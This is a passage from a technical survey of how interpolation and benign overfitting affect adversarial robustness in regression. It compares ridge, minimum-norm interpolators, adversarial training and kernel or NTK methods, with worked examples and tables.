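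In the running example, ridge can reduce the noise part of its squared norm without slowing the rate at which standard risk falls. Suppose there are $n^2$ low-variance directions, each with variance $1/n^2$, which reproduces the numbers above at $n = 100$. The interpolator's standard risk is about $2/n$, and the noise part of its squared norm is about $n$. A ridge penalty of $(\sqrt n - 1)/n$, which is 0.09 at $n = 100$, reduces the noise part to about 1 and leaves standard risk at about $2/n$. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false in this example, so at least one of its conditions must fail.

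The condition that fails concerns a quantity that Hao and Zhang call the cross effective rank,

$$s_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2\big)\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)}{\|w^*\|_2^2\,\lambda_{k+1}^2} .$$

$s_k$ is large when the directions after the $k$-th contain a lot of signal and their variances fall slowly. The theorem requires $s_k$ to be at least $n\sqrt{\max\{k^*/n,\, n/R_{k^*}\}}$ for some $k < k^*$. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the threshold is $\sqrt n = 10$ and the only $k$ below $k^* = 1$ is zero, where $s_0 = 2$. All the signal is in one direction, so ridge can suppress the tail without losing any signal there.

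Hao and Zhang also require the noise to be weak enough that the directions up to the first $k$ that reaches the threshold can be estimated reliably. No such $k$ exists here, so this requirement cannot hold either. Their remaining condition does hold. For any variance cutoff far above the tail's variance, discarding the signal in directions below the cutoff must lose much more signal than discarding only the signal in the tail.

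They note two exceptions. If the length of $w^*$ goes to zero, a larger penalty lowers adversarial risk without noticeably slowing the fall in standard risk. If the variances or the true coefficients drop off quickly, keeping only the first few directions can give both accuracy and robustness. They consider the second exception impractical because one rarely knows how many directions to keep. But the running example belongs to this class, and ridge needs no exact cutoff there, since a wide range of penalties lies between the variance of the signal and that of the tail. Whether real data look more like the running example or like their slowly decaying examples is an empirical question.

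### Making the interpolator longer

In the running example the implicit penalty is too weak to control the noise, but it can also be too strong. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs with far more features than examples, where the largest variance is at most an eighth of the total variance divided by $n$. The implicit penalty is then at least about eight times the largest variance, so the interpolator keeps at most about a ninth of each true coefficient. Multiplying the solution by a constant greater than one can undo part of this shrinkage and lower standard risk. Freeman calls this the Inflation Property.

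Standard risk is a quadratic function of the multiplier $c$, and the best value is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w_0^\top \Sigma w^*]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat w_0^\top\Sigma \hat w_0]} .$$

Freeman proves that it exceeds one when the true coefficients align sufficiently better with the high-variance directions than a random vector would. Under stronger assumptions, the gain is a fixed proportion of the error, even if the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero.

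Freeman measured only standard risk, but multiplying the coefficients by $c$ also multiplies the largest change an attacker can cause in the prediction by $c$, and the term $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2$ by $c^2$. Whether adversarial risk rises too depends on the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, because the gain in accuracy lowers standard risk.

Suppose the low-variance directions of the running example had variance 0.08 instead of 0.0001, so that $S = 800$ and the implicit penalty is 8. The best multiplier is then about 3.7, and it lowers standard risk from 0.81 to 0.59. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial risk also falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. At a budget of 1, which is only 3.5% of a typical input's length, adversarial risk rises from 1.7 to 5.9. In the original example, with $S = 1$, the best multiplier is 0.99, so inflation does not lower standard risk.

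A negative ridge penalty, which Patil and colleagues found useful for some shifted test distributions, also lengthens the solution. Freeman points out that it raises the coefficients most along the directions where the training sample varies least. On one real data set with 2,000 features, the inflated interpolator had slightly lower test error than the best negative penalty, and both beat the plain interpolator. On data of this kind, tuning for test error alone would produce a more sensitive predictor.

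### Interpolators that minimize other norms

Everything so far concerns the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. Other training methods can lead to other solutions. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) motivate *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* by noting that, in some regimes, Adam converges to the interpolator whose largest coefficient is as small as possible. A common family of alternatives minimizes the $\ell_q$ norm, $\|w\|_q = (\sum_i |w_i|^q)^{1/q}$. The Euclidean norm is the case $q = 2$, and values closer to 1 favor solutions with a few large coefficients.

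Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, give sufficient conditions for benign overfitting for every $q$ strictly between one and infinity, without assuming Gaussian inputs. The conditions resemble those for the Euclidean norm. A small set of coordinates carries the signal, the others absorb the noise, and the quantity that takes the place of $\sqrt S$ is

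$$\ell_* \approx \Big(\sum_{i \text{ in tail}} \lambda_i^{q'/2}\Big)^{1/q'}, \qquad q' = \frac{q}{q-1} .$$

Among other things, $\ell_*/\sqrt n$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the signal must go to zero.

For $q$ between 1 and 2 and variances of the form $i^{-\alpha}$, the paper shows that overfitting can be benign with a number of features that grows only as a power of $n$, provided $0 < \alpha < 2(q-1)/q$. This upper limit is 1 for $q = 2$ and 2/3 for $q = 1.5$. Exactly at the limit, the answer depends on logarithmic factors, and values of $q$ below 2 need exponentially many features. The paper's conditions for benign overfitting fail for steeper decay, and for equal variances they hold only if the signal vanishes. When $q \ne 2$, these conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so their failure does not prove that overfitting is harmful.

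Barzilai and Shamir give a counterexample at $q = 1$, where the predictor minimizes the sum of absolute values. Their inputs take only two values per coordinate, and with probability at least 1/5 the standard risk is at least $\sigma^2\ln(n)/9$. The construction needs a number of features exponential in $n$, and the same method can overfit benignly with Gaussian inputs.

Adamczak and colleagues show in their proof that the $\ell_q$ norm of the tail coefficients is within constant factors of $\sigma\sqrt n/\ell_*$ once the tail has little to fit except noise. At $q = 2$, the square of this expression is $n\sigma^2/S$ again. If neither the noise nor the signal vanishes, the benign conditions make the norm diverge. They state no theorem about adversarial risk, but the $\ell_q$ norm is the dual norm for attacks with bounded $\ell_{q'}$ norm, so adversarial risk against those attacks diverges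 too. The risk from per-coordinate attacks also diverges, because the sum of absolute values is never smaller than the $\ell_q$ norm. For $q > 2$, the same argument covers Euclidean attacks.

For $q < 2$, benign overfitting seems compatible with robustness to Euclidean attacks. For example, $q = 1.5$ with a fixed number of signal directions of variance 1 and $n^2$ tail directions of variance $1/\sqrt n$ each satisfies Barzilai and Shamir's conditions, so standard risk goes to zero. The total tail variance is $S = n^{3/2}$, much larger than $n$, so the minimum Euclidean-norm interpolator would shrink the signal to almost nothing, whereas the $\ell_{1.5}$ interpolator recovers it.

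For labels that are pure noise and features of equal variance, Adamczak and colleagues bound the squared Euclidean length of the interpolator by a constant times $n\sigma^2/S$, whatever the value of $q$. If the same order holds with a signal present, which neither paper proves, the noise part here shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and an attacker limited in Euclidean norm gains almost nothing from it. By the same rough calculation, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates grows like $n^{3/4}$, so an attacker who can change every input coordinate by a fixed amount has a larger effect as $n$ grows.

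## Adversarial training compared with minimum-norm interpolation and ridge

Ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation take no account of the attacker. Adversarial training does, by choosing the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error on the training set:

$$\min_w \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-(x_i+\Delta_i)^\top w\big)^2 .$$

For a linear predictor, the worst-case identity removes the inner maximum and leaves

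$$\min_w \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i-x_i^\top w|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Both terms inside the bracket are convex in $w$ and nonnegative, so the square of their sum is also convex, and standard solvers can minimize it.

### How the penalty differs from ridge and the lasso

With $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top w$ for the training errors, expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

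The last term is the penalty that Dohmatob and Scetbon use, which is ridge with $\mu=\varepsilon^2$ for Euclidean attacks and close to the lasso for per-coordinate attacks. The middle term, which has no counterpart in ridge or the lasso, penalizes the size of the coefficients in proportion to the average training error, so noisy labels make the penalty stronger.

When data are plentiful, the difference hardly matters. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* shows that if the signs of the training errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, Euclidean adversarial training gives a ridge solution and per-coordinate adversarial training gives a lasso solution. The condition holds only approximately, because a fit that shrinks true coefficients leaves errors that depend on the inputs. With unlimited Gaussian data, Euclidean adversarial training matches ridge exactly,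 and the penalty is the optimal one from the known-covariance problem, with label noise added to the prediction error. In the earlier two-feature example with $w^*=(1,0)$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a budget of 0.1, that penalty is about 0.09, nine times $\varepsilon^2$.

On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, the lasso and per-coordinate adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as their penalties varied. Ridge and Euclidean adversarial training also gave similar coefficients, except under strong regularization. Ridge never shrinks the coefficients all the way to zero, whereas adversarial training sets them all to exactly zero once the budget reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where the numerator uses the norm that limits the attack.

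### The interpolation threshold

With more coefficients than examples, the two methods part ways at the weak end too. Take a single training example $(x, y)$ and a Euclidean attack. The best coefficient vector points along $x$, so write it as $w = a\,y\,x/\|x\|_2^2$, where $a$ is the fraction of the label that the predictor fits. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is

$$|y|\Big(1-a+\frac{\varepsilon a}{\|x\|_2}\Big).$$

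This is a straight line in $a$. If $\varepsilon<\|x\|_2$, it slopes down and the minimum is at $a=1$, so the predictor fits the label exactly. If $\varepsilon>\|x\|_2$, the minimum is at $a=0$. The solution therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as $\varepsilon$ passes $\|x\|_2$. Ridge on the same example gives $a=\|x\|_2^2/(\|x\|_2^2+\mu)$, which changes smoothly with $\mu$ and reaches 1 only in the limit $\mu\to0$.

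*Regularization properties* proves the general version. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm solves the adversarial training problem for every budget up to a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$, and for no larger budget. For Euclidean attacks this is the usual minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w_0$. Write it as a weighted sum of the training inputs, $\hat w_0=\sum_i a_i x_i$ with $a=(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. Then

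$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{\|\hat w_0\|_2}{n\,\max_i|a_i|} .$$

To see where this comes from, start at $\hat w_0$ and allow small training errors $r_i$. The coefficient vector can then become shorter by about $\sum_i a_i r_i/\|\hat w_0\|_2$, and the objective changes by

$$2\varepsilon\|\hat w_0\|_2\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|-\varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\|\hat w_0\|_2}\Big).$$

Below the threshold, this is never negative for any errors. Above it, giving up an exact fit on the example with the largest $|a_i|$ lowers the objective. Ridge has no such threshold because it measures misfit by squared error alone. A tiny error adds almost nothing to the objective when squared, so even a weak penalty makes some misfit worthwhile.

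### What small singular values imply

Computing $\bar\varepsilon$ for a general norm means solving an optimization problem, so the paper also gives bounds in terms of the largest and smallest singular values of $X$, here $s_1$ and $s_n$:

$$s_n\le n\bar\varepsilon\le\sqrt d\,s_1 \ \text{ (Euclidean)},\qquad \frac{s_n}{\sqrt d}\le n\bar\varepsilon\le\sqrt d\,s_1\ \text{ (per coordinate)}.$$

In the Euclidean upper bound, $\sqrt n$ can replace $\sqrt d$. Since each squared singular value is $n$ times a sample variance, the Euclidean bounds become

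$$\sqrt{\hat\lambda_{\min}/n}\;\le\;\bar\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{\hat\lambda_{\max}} ,$$

where $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero sample variance.

A tiny $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ alone lowers only the lower bound on the threshold, but with ordinary noisy labels the threshold also falls. The direction with the smallest sample variance then dominates $\hat w_0$, which requires very large weights $a_i$. For equal-variance Gaussian inputs with $n=100$ and $\|w^*\|_2^2=\sigma^2=1$, a rough random-matrix calculation gives a threshold of about 0.04 at $\gamma=1.1$, 0.28 at $\gamma=2$ and 1.1 at $\gamma=10$.

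So the data sets that produce the most fragile interpolators are also the ones where adversarial training abandons interpolation soonest. A further inequality in the paper makes this precise:

$$\bar\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_0\|_*\le\frac1n\sum_i|y_i| .$$

If adversarial training returns an interpolator, an attacker with the perturbation budget used in training can change its predictions by at most the average absolute label. This is weak protection, because a change of that size can reduce a typical prediction to zero.

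### Small training budgets change nothing

When the training budget is below the threshold, adversarial training gives the same coefficients as minimum-norm interpolation, including the sensitive ones. In the previous section's benign-overfitting example, with 100 examples and 10,000 low-variance directions, the threshold is about 0.036. The table gives approximate values for larger training budgets, calculated as if the low-variance parts of the training inputs were exactly perpendicular to each other. The test budget is 0.1 in every row, and both risks measure error against the true function.

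| Training budget | Share of the true coefficient kept | Noise part of the squared norm | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.036 | 99% | 100 | 0.020 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 42 | 0.014 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 92% | 1.3 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.07 |

Training against exactly the attack used at test time does surprisingly badly. With a training budget of 0.1, the attacked error is about 0.9 on the training set but about 2.5 on new examples, measured against noisy labels, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero. The predictor lowers its training error by fitting label noise, which doesn't help on new data. Raising the training budget to 0.15 fixes most of this problem and does about as well as ridge with a penalty of 0.09.

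The experiments in *Regularization properties* support the same conclusion, though most of the results are in plots. They cover equal-variance Gaussian inputs, noisy readings of a hidden variable, random nonlinear features of the diabetes data, random projections, and genetic data from 504 wheat lines. In all five, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge and the lasso approached zero gradually. Matching the training budget to the test budget did not always give the lowest error under attack.

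With 60 examples and 200 equal-variance Gaussian inputs, the threshold should be roughly 0.5 to 0.6 by the same calculation. The reference attack in these experiments was 1% as long as the average input, or about 0.14. This is below the threshold, so training against that attack would have returned the minimum-norm interpolator.

On the wheat data with 1,000 genetic features, the lasso and per-coordinate adversarial training, when well tuned, predicted clearly better than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. With more features, the three methods performed similarly.

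Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. The usual guarantees for the lasso require a penalty proportional to the noise level $\sigma$, which is rarely known. The paper proves a comparable bound for per-coordinate adversarial training, on unattacked error at the training inputs, with a budget proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ whatever the noise level. For large $n$ this budget lies above the interpolation threshold. On the wheat data, adversarial training with a budget chosen this way did about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation. The experiment used a sixth of the theorem's constant, which was too conservative.

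### Attackers who can divide their budget

Stefansson and colleagues place adversarial training in a wider family. Their attacker assigns each training example its own budget $\varepsilon_i$, subject to

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon, \qquad 2\le p\le\infty .$$

This is equivalent to guarding against every data distribution within a certain distance of the observed one, where the distance measures how far probability has to move. At $p=\infty$ every example has the same limit, which is ordinary adversarial training. At $p=2$ the objective becomes

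$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2 ,$$

and for per-coordinate attacks this gives the square-root lasso, an older method that also needs no estimate of the noise level.

The whole family interpolates at small budgets and returns zero at large ones. The interpolation threshold is the same for every $p>2$ but usually higher at $p=2$. An interpolator has zero training error on every example, so the attacker's gain depends only on the sum of the squared budgets. For $p>2$, an equal split maximizes that sum, just as in ordinary adversarial training. For $p=2$, every full use of the budget gives the same sum, so the attacker can shift the budget towards examples with errors, and any departure from an exact fit adds more to the training loss. In the example above, the threshold rises from about 0.036 to about 0.1, so training against a more flexible attacker still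 returns the fragile interpolator at larger budgets.

Stefansson and colleagues also prove that, without an attack, the error at the training inputs falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for all these methods, and as fast as $1/n$ when few true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The required budget again does not depend on the noise level. Simulations with $p=2$, 3, 6 and $\infty$ showed both rates. The paper leaves the case where $d$ and $n$ grow together to future work.

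### The exact trade-off with equal variances

Javanmard and colleagues treat that case for Euclidean attacks and Gaussian inputs of equal variance. They first study the best that any linear predictor could achieve with unlimited data. For any weighting of standard and adversarial risk, the best coefficients are $s\,w^*$, the true coefficients $w^*$ shrunk by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. This setting has no low-variance directions, since the variance is the same in every direction.

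With $\|w^*\|_2^2=\sigma^2=1$, a budget of 0.5 and label noise counted, their formulas give:

| Share $s$ of the true coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The predictor in the third row has the lowest possible adversarial risk. Moving only halfway to it gives most of the robustness with about a quarter of the loss in accuracy. *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training* derives similar optimal curves, also with unlimited data, for an attacker who perturbs the distribution of the inputs.

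For finite samples, Javanmard and colleagues find the exact limits of both risks under adversarial training as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. These limits come from a five-variable optimization that a computer solves quickly, and they closely match simulations with $d=1{,}000$. As the number of examples per feature grows, adversarial training with a suitable budget reaches the optimal trade-off.

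The effect of adversarial training on standard risk depends on the amount of data. When $\gamma>1$, small and moderate training budgets lower standard risk because the extra shrinkage removes noise. With ten examples per feature, there is little noise to remove, and adversarial training soon hurts accuracy.

This is consistent with the interpolation threshold, below which a small budget has no effect, because for Gaussian data the threshold slowly falls to zero in the limit that Javanmard and colleagues study. The threshold depends on the largest $|a_i|$ in the sample, which grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

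Increasing the adversarial training budget also moves the double-descent peak in standard risk to a higher $\gamma$. This is consistent with the threshold rising with $\gamma$, since the predictor requires more features per example to interpolate under a larger budget.

### More parameters with the same inputs

In linear regression, adding parameters also adds inputs for the attacker to perturb. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the number of parameters from the number of inputs by using random-features regression. This model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training chooses only the $N$ output weights. The labels still come from a linear relation in $d$ Gaussian inputs, and the attacker perturbs those inputs by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

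The proof shows that the problem reduces to a linear one in high dimensions. The attacker's effect on the output is nearly the same at almost every input, so it acts like $\varepsilon$ times a fixed norm of the output weights. Each nonlinear feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. This gives an exact formula for adversarial risk, which simulations with $d=100$, $n=300$ and label noise of variance 0.5 match well.

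Error without an attack is lowest when $N/n$, the ratio of parameters to examples, is infinite, but under attack, adding parameters often increases it. With noiseless labels, $n/d=3$ examples per input dimension and attack budgets up to 0.5, adversarial risk is lowest at a finite $N$ somewhat above $n$ and then rises. With noiseless labels, a budget of 0.1 and $n/d$ equal to 100 or 1,000, adversarial risk rises with every added parameter.

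The strongest result concerns attack budgets of 1 or more, which is at least a tenth of an input's length when $d=100$. When a predictor is trained and tested against the same attack, its adversarial risk rises with $N$, peaks at some $N>n$ and then falls, but for every $N$ it stays above the risk of always predicting zero.

The benign-overfitting example above behaves the same way at a training budget of 0.1, but a larger budget fixed the problem. Hassani and Javanmard train and test with the same budget and add no ridge penalty. The curse they describe is therefore a property of this training setup, and a large network with stronger regularization might avoid it.

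### When fitting noisy labels is harmless under attack

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach a much more favorable conclusion. Their data form two clusters with centers at $+m$ and $-m$ and independent noise in every coordinate, and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. They run adversarial training by gradient descent from zero until the classifier fits every training label, wrong ones included. For Euclidean attacks, the adversarial error rate is then at most

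$$\eta+\exp\left(-C_1\Big(\frac{\|m\|_2^2-4\varepsilon\|m\|_2}{(C_2+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}-\varepsilon\Big)^2\right)$$

with high probability, for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. If $\|m\|_2$ grows like $d^r$ with $r$ above 1/4 and at most 1/2, the second term vanishes and only the unavoidable error from wrong labels remains.

Experiments with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels were consistent with this result. With a center length of $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, adversarial error fell steadily towards 10% as $d$ grew. With a center length of $d^{0.2}$, it fell at first and then rose, although the classifier still fit every training label.

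A simple classifier shows why the wrong labels do so little damage. Its weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With $n=50$, $d=100{,}000$, $\eta=0.1$, $\|m\|_2=d^{0.3}\approx32$ and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, this classifier fits all 50 labels, including the five wrong ones. The noise part of its weight vector is almost twice as long as the signal part, but each cluster center is still about 16 standard deviations from the decision boundary, compared with 32 for the ideal classifier. At that distance, a Euclidean attack of size 0.1 has little effect.

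This result relies on different assumptions from the negative results. The clusters move apart as $d$ grows, while the Euclidean budget stays bounded and must be smaller than the margin on the training data. The number of features must be at least of order $n^2\log n$, whereas $d$ is proportional to $n$ in the models of Javanmard and colleagues. For attacks closer to the per-coordinate kind, the permitted budget shrinks as $d$ grows.

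But the most important difference is between classification and regression. With this many unit-variance directions, the total tail variance $S$ is close to $d$, so the noise part of a minimum-norm regression fit would be short as well. However, the implicit penalty $S/n$ would be 2,000 in the example, while the variance along $m$ is about 1,000, so a regression would keep only a third of the true coefficient. This shrinkage does not harm a classifier, but Hao and Zhang's interpolators have to avoid it, and avoiding it makes their noise part long.

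The theorem also provides little evidence that adversarial training is responsible for the robustness. The classifier in the example was trained without adversarial examples, and the bound that Chen and colleagues prove gets worse as the perturbation budget increases. They do not show that ordinary training on the same data would produce a less robust classifier.

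## Interpolation in kernel and nonparametric regression

The damage from fitting noisy labels could come from the linear model, from the minimum-norm rule or from interpolation itself. A linear predictor can fit a label error only by changing its coefficients, which affects its predictions everywhere. A more flexible function could change sharply near one training point and stay the same elsewhere, so it might avoid this damage.

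### Very wide networks as linear models

The closest step away from linear regression is a very wide neural network. Each of its weights has to move only slightly to fit the data, so a first-order expansion around the starting weights $w_0$ describes the trained network well:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)^\top (w - w_0) .$$

This is linear regression with one feature for each weight of the network. The features are nonlinear functions of the input $x$, and the inner product between the features of two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Gradient descent on this model converges to the weights closest to $w_0$ that fit every label, so the change in the weights is the minimum-norm solution.

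Hao and Zhang extend their linear result to such a network with one layer of $m$ hidden ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $T$ be the total variance of the inputs and $S$ the part of it in the low-variance tail. Besides conditions on the tail much like those for benign overfitting, they assume that

- the width $m$ is much larger than $d^2$,
- $d$ is much larger than both $n$ and $T$, and $T$ is much larger than $n^{3/4}$,
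- the label noise has a fixed variance $\sigma^2$,
- the linearized network can represent the true function with weights within a fixed distance of $w_0$.

As $n$ grows, standard risk then goes to zero, while adversarial risk is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2 \sigma^2\, \frac{nS}{T^2} ,$$

which grows without limit. If the tail holds nearly all the variance, this is $\varepsilon^2$ times the $n\sigma^2/S$ of the linear model. The growth can be slow. In their example, with $n^2$ inputs, the lower bound on adversarial risk grows like $n^{1/5}$, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it about fourfold.

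Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the assumptions about the true function effectively turn the network back into a linear model. Another problem is that, with Hao and Zhang's scaling, the squared length of the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ is about $T/d$, which goes to zero, so moving the weights a fixed distance barely changes the output. The output of the starting network shrinks at the same rate. The true function therefore also goes to zero, so always predicting zero would have a vanishing standard risk too. The theorem shows that label noise can make a wide network fragile while hardly affecting its average error, but little follows from it about networks that have learned something.

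### Fitting noisy labels with any function

Peng and Yang, in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, drop both the linear model and the minimum-norm rule. Their inputs fill the unit cube in a fixed number of dimensions $d$, with a density that is nowhere close to zero or infinity, so there are no low-variance directions. The true function $f^*$ has smoothness $s$. For $s \le 1$ this means that $f^*$ changes by at most a constant times $\|x-z\|^s$ between two inputs $x$ and $z$, and larger values of $s$ also limit its derivatives. The predictor $\hat f$ can be any function, found by any method, that comes within a tolerance $\delta$ of every training label:

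$$|\hat f(x_i) - y_i| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } i .$$

Without an attack, exact interpolation ($\delta = 0$) need not slow learning at all. Some interpolators reach a standard risk of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, which is the best guarantee that any method can give for functions of smoothness $s$. Under attack, the best guarantee without the interpolation requirement is of order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)} ,$$

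where the first term reflects how much $f^*$ itself can change within the attacker's reach. For predictors that must stay within $\delta$ of every label, Peng and Yang prove that a third term appears:

$$\int \mathbb{E} \max_{i:\, \|x_i - x\| \le \varepsilon} \big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2 \, dx .$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the label noise of example $i$, and $(a)_+$ equals $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum runs over the training points within the attacker's reach and counts as zero if there are none.

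Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. Each label is then pure noise, and the prediction at $x_i$ must have absolute value at least $|\xi_i| - \delta$. An attacker who can reach several training points moves the test input to the one with the largest label noise.

No interpolator can avoid this adversarial error, but some keep it within a constant factor of the minimum. Peng and Yang construct one by starting from a good ordinary estimator and changing it only in tiny neighborhoods of the training points, so that it spikes up or down to meet each label. The spikes can be smooth, and they are so narrow that random test inputs almost never land on one, but an attacker can target them.

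So interpolation by itself harms robustness, but not in the same way as in linear regression. There, fitting the label noise required a coefficient vector with a large norm, which an attacker could exploit at every input. Here, the attacker exploits individual noisy labels near the test point.

### How close a fit is too close

The size of the noise term depends on how many training points the attacker can reach, which is about $n\varepsilon^d$ up to a constant factor. With Gaussian noise and a tolerance of at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, which Peng and Yang call the high-interpolation regime, the results are:

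| Training points within reach | Order of the noise term |
|---|---|
| $n\varepsilon^d$ goes to zero | $n\varepsilon^d$ |
| $n\varepsilon^d$ stays above a positive constant | at least a constant, so adversarial risk cannot go to zero |
| $n\varepsilon^d$ exceeds a constant times $\log n$ | $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, which grows without limit |

The logarithm appears because the largest of $N$ squared Gaussian errors is about $2\sigma^2 \ln N$. Since $f^*$ is bounded, always predicting zero does better than every interpolator in the last row once $N$ is large enough.

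In the low-interpolation regime, the tolerance is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the noise term no longer affects the rate. "Interpolation" is a loose term here, because the largest of a million Gaussian label errors is typically about $5\sigma$, and a predictor that may miss every label by that much doesn't have to fit the noise. Peng and Yang also show that a tolerance of this order is nearly necessary. If it grows as a power of $\log n$ smaller than $1/2$, and $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, adversarial risk falls more slowly than any power of $n$.

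More data put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, so an attack of fixed size does more damage to an interpolator. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, and it does not affect an estimator that smooths over the noise. For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit interval, the true function is zero, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.01. With 1,000 examples, about 20 training points lie within reach of a typical test input, and an exact interpolator has an adversarial risk of at least $4.9\sigma^2$. With 10,000 examples, about 200 lie within reach, and the risk is at least $9.0\sigma^2$.

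Higher dimension has the opposite effect because it spreads the training points out. With a million examples and an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the average number of training points within reach is about 190,000 in one dimension and about 0.06 in ten. In ten dimensions the noise term is only about $0.06\sigma^2$.

### Simulations and fuel-economy data

Peng and Yang compared several estimators on 80 examples with inputs between −2 and 2, true function $x^3 - x$ and noise variance 0.5. The table gives each estimator's median risk, measured against the true function, over 100 repetitions.

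| Method | Fit to the labels | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
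| Minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three predictors differ only at the training points, so they are indistinguishable in a test without an attack. The attacker can reach two training points on average, and the noise term for an exact fit is about 0.73. The singular-kernel method, which gives nearby training points enormous weight, therefore incurs little more than the unavoidable error. The minimum-norm network seems to incur several times as much, although its result varied widely between repetitions. The choice of interpolator therefore still affects the error under attack, even though no choice eliminates it.

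The curse of sample size also appeared with the singular-kernel method. With the true function $x + \cos(3x)$ and a budget of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples raised the method's adversarial risk from 1.233 to 2.246, while the risk of ordinary local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

In their real-data experiment, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower, with all inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the error on unattacked test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under attacks of up to 0.1 per input, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attacked error reached its minimum at epoch 20, slightly before the unattacked error reached its own. With seven inputs, the attacked error grew less relative to the unattacked error, as the theory predicts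 for higher dimensions. But the extra inputs also carried useful information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

### Stopping before the network interpolates

Hou and colleagues apply this way of thinking to the NTK itself, in a fixed dimension and for networks with two or more hidden layers. They measure smoothness slightly differently, by the average size of the derivatives, and assume $s > d/2$. Gradient flow from a zero output, stopped at time

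$$t = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)} ,$$

reaches the best possible rate under attack. If training continues until the network fits every label, adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$ whenever $n\varepsilon^d$ grows without limit. The network and the data are the same in both cases, and only the stopping time differs.

The theorem guarantees this damage only after time $n^{1+6/d}$, which can be far beyond the best stopping time. With $d = 10$, $s = 5.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the two times are about 63,000 and 37, ignoring constants. Experiments on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on ten-variable diabetes data give some evidence about what happens between these times. In all three, adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. The rise was steep in one dimension, while in the other two the risk leveled off above its minimum.

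Changing the kernel does not help either. Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a very narrow spike to the kernel lets an interpolator predict well on average even in a fixed dimension. Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk of this interpolator still diverges, because it fits noise with the kind of local spikes that an attacker looks for.

### Noisy labels in high dimensions

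Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterized networks that nearly interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness, which is too strong a claim for high-dimensional data. Their rates describe the worst case over all smooth functions, with $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, and the noise term is small whenever few training points lie within the attacker's reach.

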